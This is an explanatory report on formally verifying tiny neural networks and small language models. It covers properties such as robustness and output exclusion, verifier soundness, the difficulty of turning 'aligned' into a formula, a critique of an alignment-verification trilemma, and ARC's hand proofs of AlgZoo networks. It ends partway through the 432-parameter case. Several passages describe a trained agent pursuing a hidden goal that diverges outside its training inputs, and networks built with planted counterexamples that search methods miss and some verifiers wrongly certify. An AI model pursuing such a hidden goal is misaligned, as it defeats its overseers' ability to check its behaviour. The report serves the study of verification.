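# Proving that a tiny neural network is aligned, or that a small language model can never produce a given output

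## What it means to prove something about a neural network

Neural network verification means proving that a network has a stated property on every input in a stated set. It belongs to formal methods, the branch of computer science in which people describe a system and its requirements mathematically, then determine by proof or algorithm whether the system meets them. Verification is relevant to two questions in AI safety. One is whether anyone can prove that a very small network is aligned, meaning roughly that it behaves as its designers intend. The other is whether anyone can prove that a small language model will never produce a particular output. Ordinary testing does not provide either kind of proof.

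### A network is a fixed function

A neural network maps a list of numbers to another list of numbers, and it does so in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers (the weights), adds some further numbers (the biases) and passes each result through a simple function called an activation. The activation most common in verification work is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

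The ReLU function leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Each unit that computes one such value is a neuron, and the weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Training adjusts the parameters. Once training ends, they are fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function. Nobody wrote it as a program, but it still follows a precise sequence of instructions, as *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) observes, so in principle we can prove things about it.

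One of Bollig's examples is a network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) computes the larger of its two inputs. At (3, 5), its three neurons have the values 0, 5 and 0, so the output is 5. A short proof covers all pairs of real numbers. The last two terms always add up to x₂. If x₁ is greater than x₂, the first term is x₁ − x₂ and the total is x₁. Otherwise, the first term is 0 and the total is x₂. A finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs because a ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions.

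Trained networks seldom have such tidy weights. Bollig sets beside this one a second network of the same shape:

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

Here g(3, 2) is 3.049 and g(4, 9) is 9.026, which suggests that g also approximately computes the maximum. Whether it does depends on how much error we allow and which inputs we consider.

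### From a prompt to a string

A language model is a network that scores the possible continuations of a text, and nearly all current ones use a design called the transformer. Software first splits the prompt (the text given to the model) into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and adds another vector for the token's position. The next step is called attention. For each position, the model computes a score against that position and every earlier one, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, mixes the vectors of those positions in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the current position's vector. In most transformers, a small layered network of the kind described above then processes each position separately, and both steps repeat many times.

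At the last position, a final table of weights turns the vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The program then chooses the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would choose the third token in the example about one time in eleven. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it chooses a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

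Under greedy decoding, this loop is a fixed function from prompts to strings, but sampling can produce different strings from the same prompt. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, since e to any power is positive. A claim that a model "never" produces something must therefore specify the decoding rule to have a definite meaning.

A transformer can be small enough to write out in full. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained models to output the largest of four integers. The vocabulary is the integers from 0 to 63, and every prompt is four tokens long. Each model has a single layer of attention followed only by the final table of weights, and its prediction is the token with the highest logit.

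### The form of a claim

Nearly every claim in this field has the same shape:

for every x in D, P(f(x)) holds.

Here f is the network, D is the domain, meaning the set of inputs the proof covers, and P is the property, which may mention x as well as f(x). The specification is the property written so that a machine can check it. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses properties which require only that some number computed from the output be positive. For an image classifier, that number can be the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, and D can be the set of images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. If the number is positive throughout D, no change of that size can alter the label.

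The negation of such a claim is "some x in D breaks P", and such an x is called a counterexample. Exactly one of the two statements is true, and verification tools commonly work on the negation. *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (2023) gives a toy case in which the claim is that a certain network's output stays below 25 whenever its inputs are non-negative. The tool searches for non-negative inputs that make the output at least 25. It finds (0, 4), which produces 28, so the claim is false. If the tool had established that no such input exists, it would have proved the claim.

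The same reversal works for text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) considers a transformer that should accept an input only if every key in it has a permitted value directly after it. To verify this, we check whether the transformer accepts any input in which a key lacks one.

Bollig's untidy network g shows how much turns on the domain. Take the claim that g(x₁, x₂) always lies within 0.1 of the larger input. The pairs (3, 2) and (4, 9) both pass. But g(4, 93) is 92.79, which is off by 0.21, so over all pairs of real numbers the claim is false. Now let D contain only pairs in which both inputs lie between 1 and 10. Throughout this D the first two neurons are positive, so only the third can switch on or off, and that leaves two cases. Multiplying out gives the difference between the output and the larger input:

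- if x₂ ≥ x₁, the difference is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂;
- if x₁ > x₂, the difference is 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂.

When both inputs are between 1 and 10, each expression stays between −0.006 and 0.07. So the claim is true at all of the infinitely many points in this domain, even though the weights have no obvious pattern.

### Why passed tests do not add up to a proof

A single counterexample refutes a claim about all of a network's inputs, but passing tests does not prove the claim, because it also covers the inputs nobody tried. For example, *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), includes a ten-parameter network that should output the position of the smaller of two numbers. It errs on about one in 13,000 random inputs. A tester who tried a thousand random inputs would therefore see no errors about 93 per cent of the time.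 With ten thousand inputs, they would still see none nearly half the time.

Searching for failures, rather than only sampling inputs, helps a tester find them, but a search can also miss some. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain planted inputs while classifying nearby inputs correctly. They then attacked the networks with standard search methods, one of which made a thousand fresh starts of five thousand steps each. After they discarded every planted input that an attack found, 206 remained. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted inputs lay extremely near the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, which helps to explain why the attacks missed them.

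Testing becomes proof when the number of possible inputs is finite and every one is tested. The transformers of Gross and colleagues have 64⁴ possible prompts, or 16,777,216, and a computer can run them all. The researchers chose four-token prompts because exhaustive testing was not feasible for longer ones. The average accuracy over 151 trained models was 99.92 per cent, so for a typical model the exhaustive run proves the exact accuracy and shows that the model is not perfectly correct. Exhaustive testing is infeasible for GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 of them, which allows more than 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ prompts of full length.

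### Sound, complete, and "unknown"

A verification method is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every true property of the kind it handles. Either is easy to achieve alone, because a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

Papers define soundness and completeness somewhat differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines them much as above. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a sound method to report only genuine counterexamples, while the survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes that requirement part of completeness. This difference is less important because anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it.

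According to that survey, a solver may return one of three results: the property holds, it is violated, or its status is unknown. The third result follows from how the faster methods work. Suppose both of g's inputs are between 1 and 10, and the claim is that its output stays below 11. This is true, since the output never exceeds the larger input by more than 0.07. A quick method might work out the range of each neuron separately and then combine the extremes. The second neuron's value is at most 11.2 and the third's is at most 9.27. With the first neuron and the weights included, the output is at most 19.74. That bound is correct but much too loose, because the second neuron peaks at (1, 10) and the third at (10, 1), and no single input achieves both. Since 19.74 is not below 11, the method cannot certify the claim, and it has no counterexample either, so it can only return "unknown".

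When an incomplete method returns "unknown", that is no evidence that the property fails. People accept incomplete methods because they are quicker, and complete ones can require a great deal of computation as networks grow. For some time, those verifying transformers had little choice. The verification methods that Sälzer and colleagues surveyed in 2024 were all incomplete.

Without soundness, a certified result means little, and a method that is sound on paper can still have unsound software. When Zhou and colleagues ran four established verifiers on their networks with planted counterexamples, three of them (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) certified some properties that were known to be false. For α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the cause was a shared software library that correctly handled averaging windows only when they moved by exactly their own width. The windows in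 the tested networks moved by a different amount, and the library produced wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since corrected the error.

One protection against such errors is a certificate, a record that lets someone else check a proof without finding it again. A counterexample is enough to certify that a claim is false, but the certificate for a true claim has to contain more. For g on inputs from 1 to 10, it could consist of the two expressions for the difference and the fact that the first two neurons are always positive, all of which a reader can confirm directly. The proofs of Gross and colleagues combine a mathematical argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates a model's accuracy with a record of that calculation for the model at hand. Some verifiers now produce independently checkable proofs of their results, although Zhou and colleagues note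 that this work is tied to particular verifiers and does not help with most others.

### How small is small

The words "tiny" and "small" cover several orders of magnitude in parameter count here. The ten-parameter network from AlgZoo is near the bottom of the range. Another AlgZoo network has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. ARC's researchers have tried hard to understand it fully but have not succeeded. The transformers that pick the largest of four integers have 8,320 parameters each: 128 for positions, 2,048 for looking up tokens, 4,096 for attention and 2,048 for producing logits.

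GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, some fifteen thousand times as many, and is very small for a language model by current standards. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, released in late 2026 with downloadable weights, lists 2.8 trillion. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 survey of the field, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing parameter counts for several of the largest closed models.

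In this report, a tiny network has between about ten and some tens of thousands of parameters. Small language models range from transformers with around eight thousand parameters, like those of Gross and colleagues, to models the size of GPT-2 small. The largest open model is more than twenty thousand times the size of GPT-2 small.

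## Turning "aligned" into a property that can be checked

A verifier needs a network f, a domain D and a property P. The word "aligned" specifies neither D nor P. People usually mean by it that a system acts in accordance with human intentions or values, but these do not define a single target, as Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Intentions and values differ between people, conflict with each other and change over time. Even one person's intention can be an explicit instruction, the broader goal behind it, or whatever outcome that person would have endorsed. A proof therefore needs a target fixed before the system runs. Otherwise, almost any harmful result can later be called unintended, and nobody can test the claim of alignment.

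Simple tasks raise the same difficulty. To prove that an image classifier recognises dogs, we would first have to define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a dog. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write that definition would probably not need the network. People can define narrower properties instead.

### Six properties that a verifier can use

The most demanding property is a correct answer on every input. For a network that should sort m numbers, with y = f(x), the claim is:

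for every x in D: y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₘ, and y is a rearrangement of x.

Both halves are necessary, since a network that always outputs zeros satisfies the first.

Sometimes it is easier to supply a program that computes the right answer than to describe the answer in a formula. If r is that reference program and ε is the error we allow, the claim becomes:

for every x in D: |f(x) − r(x)| ≤ ε.

The reference can also be a larger network, in which case a proof allows an engineer to replace it with the smaller one.

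Where nobody can define the right answer, we can still require the answer to be stable. This property is called robustness. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write it for a particular input x̂ as:

for every x with ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

The double bars denote distance, and ε and δ are small constants. For a classifier, the conclusion becomes c(x) = c(x̂), where c(x) is the label with the highest score for x.

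A related requirement is that the network ignore changes that should be irrelevant. Suppose that a network decides on loans, and K is the set of features it may legitimately use. Bollig expresses fairness as:

for every x and x′ in D: if xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every i in K, then c(x) = c(x′).

One checkable property is that irrelevant changes to the input don't change the output. For example, two applicants who differ only in gender must get the same decision. Similarly, a network that predicts an election from a list of voters' ages must make the same prediction if the list is reordered.

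For a network that controls a device, engineers can list hazardous situations H and the commands B that would be unacceptable in them:

for every x in H: c(x) is not in B.

The oldest benchmark in the field has this form. Its network advises an aircraft on how to avoid an intruder, and one property to check is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

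Output exclusion is the corresponding property for a language model. Let G(p) be the string that the model produces from prompt p under greedy decoding with a fixed length limit, and let w be the forbidden string:

for every p in D: G(p) does not contain w.

If we care only about the next token, the claim is that for every p in D, some other token has a higher logit than the forbidden one.

For ReLU networks, Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any property built from linear expressions, comparisons and logical words such as "and", "not" and "for every". The algorithm replaces each neuron y = ReLU(z) with the statement "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z". This turns the whole claim into a formula of linear real arithmetic, which a known procedure can decide. The formulas can become very long. In the sorting claim, "rearrangement" becomes a list of all possible orders, which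 has 3,628,800 entries for ten numbers. The theorem doesn't cover transformers because softmax uses exponentials, but we can in principle decide output exclusion for a finite set of prompts by running them all.

Researchers have mostly verified robustness around particular inputs, according to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which describes software for specifying and verifying a wider range of properties. VNN-LIB, the standard specification language, reflects that focus. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that it can describe only one network at a time, so it can't be used to compare two, and that the one-line robustness formula takes a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB to write out for an image classifier.

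### The formula and the intention behind it

A correct proof establishes the formula, but the formula may not express what its author meant. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which leaves 1, 2, 3, 4, or deleting every number that occurs more than once, which leaves 1, 3, 4. We could prove a program correct under either reading, and only the person who gave the instruction knows which one they meant.

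A specification can also be true to the intention but too weak. Lahiri describes one for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". But an empty list always satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include the shared elements. An automated check found this gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions.

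Most of the six properties have trivial solutions like this. A network that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly robust and never discriminates. An aircraft network that always advises a hard left turn never advises "clear of conflict" at the wrong moment, and a language model that stops immediately never produces the forbidden string. Only requiring a correct answer on every input, or agreement with a reference program, determines what the network must do.

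Proof tools give little help with any of this. In the online discussion *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?*, one participant notes that even experienced practitioners sometimes get specifications wrong. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of a reward function, so that training rewards the wrong behaviour, the error is probably in the specification itself, and a theorem prover would then verify the wrong thing.

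The domain is part of the specification, and it can be wrong too. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that the inputs a network will receive in operation usually have no precise definition. The common substitute is a small region around each training example, which may leave out inputs that matter.

A property of single outputs may also miss the purpose of the whole system. Most work on the aircraft networks verified individual pieces of advice, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the network and the moving aircraft together and found collisions. To cover the purpose, the claim must include the control loop. If s₀ is the starting situation and each later situation sₜ₊₁ follows from sₜ and the command f(sₜ), it reads:

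for every s₀ in D and every t up to T: sₜ is not a collision.

### Behaviour and goals

All these formulas concern behaviour, and it is possible to define alignment in the same way. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, start from a human's reward function R, which gives each state of the world a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value in a state is the total reward we can expect if it starts there, with later rewards counting for less. The policy is aligned to within ε if:

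for every state s: (best possible value in s) − (the policy's value in s) ≤ ε.

Once somebody has written down R, this is a claim of the usual form. But "aligned" can also mean that a system pursues the right goal. For Brown and colleagues, a robot that rationally maximises its own reward function R′ is aligned if every policy optimal under R′ is also optimal under R.

R′ cannot be identified from behaviour alone, because infinitely many reward functions make the same policy optimal, and a function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Brown and colleagues find that exact verification is impossible for someone who can only ask the robot which actions it would take. It becomes possible if the robot's rewards are a weighted sum of features that the human also uses, and the human can ask for the weights or for the robot's preferences between courses of action. A trained network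 does not normally come with a list of these reward weights.

A small example shows the problem. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. We can reduce this to two networks that score objects, with the agent walking to whichever object scores highest. Let d be 1 for a door and 0 for anything else, and let r be 1 for a red object and 0 for anything else:

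- the door network computes ReLU(d);
- the red network computes ReLU(r).

If the training mazes contain only red doors (d = r = 1) and objects that are neither red nor doors (d = r = 0), both networks give the red doors a score of 1 and the other objects a score of 0, so no property of their outputs on this domain can distinguish them. If a blue door and a red cushion are added, the door network sends the agent to the door and the red network sends it to the cushion.

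If we enlarge the domain to all four combinations of d and r, four runs are enough to tell the networks apart. So the difference in goals was a difference in behaviour on inputs the original domain left out. When D contains every input a fixed network can ever receive, a hidden goal can't affect any behaviour outside D. The network's internals could still matter if someone trained it further or built it into another system.

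### Whether a sorting network has a goal

A network that only sorts numbers may not have a goal at all. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the term for systems that search through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that. By this standard, a sorting network that consists of a few fixed additions and ReLUs has no goal, even though it serves a purpose.

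*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about simple controllers. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. A trained policy with frozen weights is generally not an agent either. But the designers would have built a different thermostat for a different heater, and retraining would have produced a different policy. The paper therefore counts the thermostat as an agent when we consider it together with the process that created it.

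There is also a case for speaking of goals here. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can describe anything with outputs as pursuing a goal, even a rock rolling down a hill. Whether the description is meaningful depends on a standard we choose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's standard is usefulness, and "it keeps the room at 20 degrees" is a useful summary of a thermostat. *Agents and Devices* (2018) makes the question a calculation. We find the goal that best explains a system's actions and the mechanical rule that best explains them, then compare how probable the actions are under each.

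Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such measurements are objective. A mouse that runs towards cheese may be after that piece, any cheese or any food, and the result depends on which goal the researcher chose to model. Examining a system's internal states has not resolved the question either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, fitted a goal-directed description as it navigated a grid, but replacing parts of those states did not reliably change its behaviour.

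A tiny network can be verified without settling whether it has goals. Saying that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees is a way of predicting what it will do, and a description of its control loop gives the same prediction exactly. Attributing a goal to the network adds information only if it predicts behaviour outside D, the set of inputs the proof covers.

### The alignment-verification trilemma

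More generally, Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no procedure for certifying alignment over the full input domain can be sound, complete and tractable at once, but that any two of these can be achieved together. A tractable procedure runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

The argument first appeared in March 2026 and rested on three barriers:

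- Computation: deciding whether a network has an alignment property is NP-hard for ReLU networks and undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation.
- Goals: observing a system's behaviour does not identify its goal.
- Evidence: a fast procedure can examine only finitely many inputs, while alignment concerns infinitely many.

The computational barrier rests on established theorems, but Agarwal applies them too broadly, to "any non-trivial" property of a ReLU network. "The output at zero is positive" is a non-trivial property, and running the network once is enough to check it. Agarwal acknowledges that the undecidability result does not strictly apply to deployed language models, because they have fixed context windows and finite precision.

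The barrier about goals conflicts with the rest of the argument. The proof of undecidability requires alignment to depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function must both be aligned or both be misaligned, whatever their goals. But the March version also assumed that such networks could differ in alignment. Its evidence came from networks that agree on their training data but compute different functions, like the door and red networks. A revision in May 2026 dropped this barrier and kept the other two.

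To illustrate the barrier of evidence, Agarwal uses a family of classifiers for numbers between 0 and 1. Each has one parameter, θ, and outputs 1 if its input is greater than θ. A classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries no input in that interval cannot tell the aligned one from the misaligned one.

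That is true of testers, but by Agarwal's own definition a verifier has the network itself, so it can read θ and compare it with 0.05. This check is sound, complete and immediate. Even a tester who can only run the classifier can judge every member of the family correctly, except the one with θ exactly 0.05, by trying the single input 0.05. A proof also doesn't have to examine inputs one at a time, as Bollig's three-neuron maximum network shows.

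So only the computational barrier remains. It limits procedures that must work for all networks, but does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Großmann, who cites Agarwal's result with approval, also notes that such worst-case theorems do not rule out verifying restricted systems and properties. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) derives a similar trilemma for general AI that can modify itself, but allows that a proof may be possible for one fixed system at one moment, and a tiny network with frozen weights is such a system.

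Agarwal's own experiment shows that a single small case can be much easier to check. It uses a 129-parameter network with two inputs, 32 ReLU neurons and one output. The network was trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Agarwal applied bound propagation, which computes a guaranteed range for each neuron's value, layer by layer. This certified the property on boxes covering up to 49 per cent of the square of inputs, but was inconclusive for the largest boxes. On the whole square, it guaranteed only an output of at least 0.0002.

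Agarwal interprets this shortfall as the gap the theorem predicts, but a more exact method would close it. Each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value in the square must occur at a corner of one of the pieces. Computing the output at every corner therefore shows whether the property holds. This method is sound and complete for every network with two inputs and a single layer of ReLU neurons, and it is tractable because the number of pieces grows roughly quadratically with the number of neurons.

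Agarwal accepts more limited guarantees. Exact verification is practical for moderate-sized components, such as embedded controllers, if we don't require it to be fast. Faster methods can give sound results within a restricted domain, but Agarwal warns that making the domain match the inputs a system will receive can be harder than the verification itself.

### Reading a claim that a network was "verified as aligned"

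Agarwal recommends that every safety claim state what its guarantee covers and what falls outside it. For a small network, a reader should be able to find the answers to these questions:

- Which property did the proof establish? The claim should give the formula, and the reader should check whether a useless network, such as one with a constant output, would also satisfy it.
- Which inputs does the domain contain, and how do they compare with those the network will receive in use?
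- Which decoding rule or control loop does the proof assume? For a language model, this includes the length limit. For a controller, it includes the model of the device and the number of steps.
- Who wrote the specification, did they fix it before seeing the result, and how did they check that it expresses what the network's users want?

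## A ten-parameter network proved correct by hand, and a 432-parameter one that resists

ARC released the AlgZoo networks in January 2026. They show how far a person can get in proving by hand that a network answers correctly on every input. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and cover four tasks, all with exact answers. ARC's researchers have spent by far the most time on one task, finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

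The networks for this task are recurrent, which means that they read the sequence one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Between steps, the network keeps a hidden state h, a list with one number for each of its d neurons. For a sequence x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, the calculation is:

- h₀ = 0
- hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Wʰʰhₜ + Wʰⁱxₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1
- logits = Wᵒʰhₙ

The d weights in Wʰⁱ multiply the new number, the d² weights in Wʰʰ multiply the old state, and the nd weights in Wᵒʰ produce one logit for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest logit, counting from 0. There are no biases, so a network with d = 2 neurons and n = 2 numbers has 10 parameters, one with d = 4 and n = 3 has 32, and one with d = 16 and n = 10 has 432.

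### The proof for ten parameters

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The claim to prove is:

for every x₀ and x₁ with x₀ ≠ x₁: the network outputs the position of the smaller number.

The domain leaves out ties because they have no right answer. ARC gives a set of hand-chosen weights for which the claim is true, written here row by row:

Wʰⁱ = (1, −1), Wʰʰ = ((−1, 1), (1, −1)), Wᵒʰ = ((1, −1), (−1, 1))

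The proof needs one fact, that ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z.

1. After the first number, the hidden state is h₁ = (ReLU(x₀), ReLU(−x₀)).
2. Multiplying by Wʰʰ gives (−ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(−x₀), ReLU(x₀) − ReLU(−x₀)), which equals (−x₀, x₀).
3. The second number adds (x₁, −x₁), so h₂ = (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)).
4. The first logit is ReLU(x₁ − x₀) − ReLU(x₀ − x₁), which equals x₁ − x₀. The second is its negative, x₀ − x₁.

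If x₀ is smaller, the first logit is positive and the second is negative, so the network outputs position 0. If x₁ is smaller, the signs reverse and it outputs position 1. For the pair (3, 5), the hidden state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0), the logits are 2 and −2, and the network correctly outputs position 0.

### The trained version and its error rate

The claim is false for the trained network of the same shape, which is wrong on about one in 13,000 random input pairs drawn from a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. We can derive that error rate from the weights, and the derivation also shows where the errors occur.

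We can rescale each neuron without changing the network's output by multiplying the weights that lead into it by a positive number and dividing the weights that lead out of it by the same number. After rescaling, ARC found Wʰⁱ = (1, −1), as in the hand-built version. The other weights have the same signs as in that version, but not the same sizes. If we write Wʰʰ as ((−p, q), (r, −s)), then p and s are at most 1, and q and r are at least 1.

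Let Δ be the second logit minus the first, so that the network outputs position 1 when Δ is positive. Working through the two steps gives:

- if x₀ > 0: Δ = B·ReLU(rx₀ − x₁) − A·ReLU(x₁ − px₀)
- if x₀ < 0: Δ = B·ReLU(sx₀ − x₁) − A·ReLU(x₁ − qx₀)

Here A and B are positive constants that come from the output weights. Each line covers three cases, depending on which ReLUs are on. The plane of possible inputs therefore divides into six wedges around the origin, called the network's linear regions, and Δ is linear on each.

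Take x₀ > 0. If x₁ is above rx₀, only the A term is on, so Δ is negative and the network outputs position 0. That is correct, because r is at least 1 and x₁ must be the larger number. If x₁ is below px₀, only the B term is on, and the output is position 1, which is correct too. When x₁ lies between px₀ and rx₀, both terms are on:

Δ = (Ap + Br)x₀ − (A + B)x₁

In this middle wedge the network switches its answer where x₁ = kx₀, with k = (Ap + Br)/(A + B). It should switch where x₁ = x₀, so it is always right only if k is exactly 1. In the trained network, k differs from 1 by about one part in 2,048. If k is slightly more than 1, for example, the pair (1, 1.0002) makes Δ positive, and the network outputs position 1 although the smaller number is at position 0. Negative values of x₀ work the same way, with q and s in place of r and p. In the hand-built network these four weights equal 1, and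 the middle wedges shrink to the line x₁ = x₀.

The errors therefore fill two thin slivers, one on each side of the origin, between the line where the network switches and the line where it should. Each sliver spans about 1/4,096 of a radian, so together they span about 1/2,048. Gaussian pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is the slivers' share of a full circle, which is about one in 2π × 2,048, or one in 12,900. ARC measured a very close rate by running the network.

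The same calculation proves a weaker claim that is true of the trained network. The network's output is correct for every pair in which x₁ differs from x₀ by more than a thousandth of x₀'s size.

### What counts as a full understanding

ARC says that it fully understands this network, and it has a numerical test for that. The test is called surprise accounting, and the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* introduced it in 2024 with this formula:

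total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The unit is the bit, the surprise of correctly calling one toss of a fair coin. The first term counts the coincidences the explanation relies on, and the second measures how surprising the network's behaviour remains once we accept the explanation.

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE on all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as correctly predicting 256 coin tosses, so the total of explanation and remaining surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three-quarters of random inputs, so the total falls to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so the last gate computes "A or not A". An explanation that checks this pattern gate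 by gate takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

An explanation amounts to full understanding if its total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of 2⁴⁰ random networks, for example, would be 40 bits of optimisation. For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1;
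- 4 bits for checking which of Δ's two coefficients is larger in each of the four outer wedges;
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the two middle wedges, at 11 bits each.

The total is about 40 bits. The second item looks unnecessary, because in the outer wedges the ratio of the coefficients is p, q, r or s, and the first item already covers their sizes. ARC did not measure how much optimisation the training involved, but argues that 40 bits is plausible because training probably had to make the middle coefficients almost equal to get such high accuracy.

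### Why checking every region stops working

Six regions are few enough to check one by one, but larger networks can have far more. Each on-off pattern of the ReLUs can define a separate region, and a network with d neurons that runs for n steps applies ReLU nd times, so it has at most 2ⁿᵈ patterns. The limit is 16 for the ten-parameter network, 4,096 for the 32-parameter one, and 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, for the 432-parameter one.

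No input produces most of these patterns. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved that the average number of regions a straight line crosses in the input space of a randomly initialised network grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Their second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), concludes that the total number of regions also stays far below its theoretical maximum, both before and during training. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives their bound on the average total, which is proportional to (TN)ᵐ/m! for N neurons and m inputs, where m is smaller than N and T is a constant that depends on the network's parameters.

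With 160 ReLUs, ten inputs and T = 1, the formula gives about 3 × 10¹⁵ regions. This is a rough guide, because the result concerns ordinary layered networks with random weights and leaves out a constant factor. The formula is consistent with ARC's statement that the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, because each extra step in these networks also adds an input. Substituting N = dn and m = n gives roughly (2.7Td)ⁿ, which is exponential in the length of the sequence. With a fixed number of inputs, the formula would grow much more slowly.

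The region-by-region method involves too many regions to work as an explanation. Even at one bit per region, its surprise would be around 10¹⁵ bits. If each of the 432 weights takes up 32 bits, the whole network is under 14,000 bits, and the optimisation that selected it cannot exceed that. The method is also less efficient than plain testing, since ten thousand random sequences are enough to measure an accuracy of about 95 per cent with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

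### The 32-parameter network

The network with four neurons and three numbers is correct on 98.5 per cent of Gaussian sequences. Checking all its regions would be possible, but ARC would not regard the result as an adequate explanation. ARC's researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to estimate the accuracy with fewer calculations. They produced two mechanistic estimates, which are deduced from the weights rather than from sampled runs. The two use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation.

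The estimates were roughly as efficient as random sampling, and ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands the network, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a better set of hand-chosen weights, with 99.99 per cent accuracy, but even the hand-built network does not answer every input correctly.

### What is known about the 432-parameter network

For ten numbers and sixteen neurons, the researchers looked for neurons whose values have a recognisable meaning. Neurons 2 and 4 (the numbering starts from 0) are nearly independent of the others. At each step their weights approximately compute:

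- new neuron 2 = ReLU(neuron 2 + neuron 4)
- new neuron 4 = ReLU(x − neuron 2 − neuron 4), where x is the number just read

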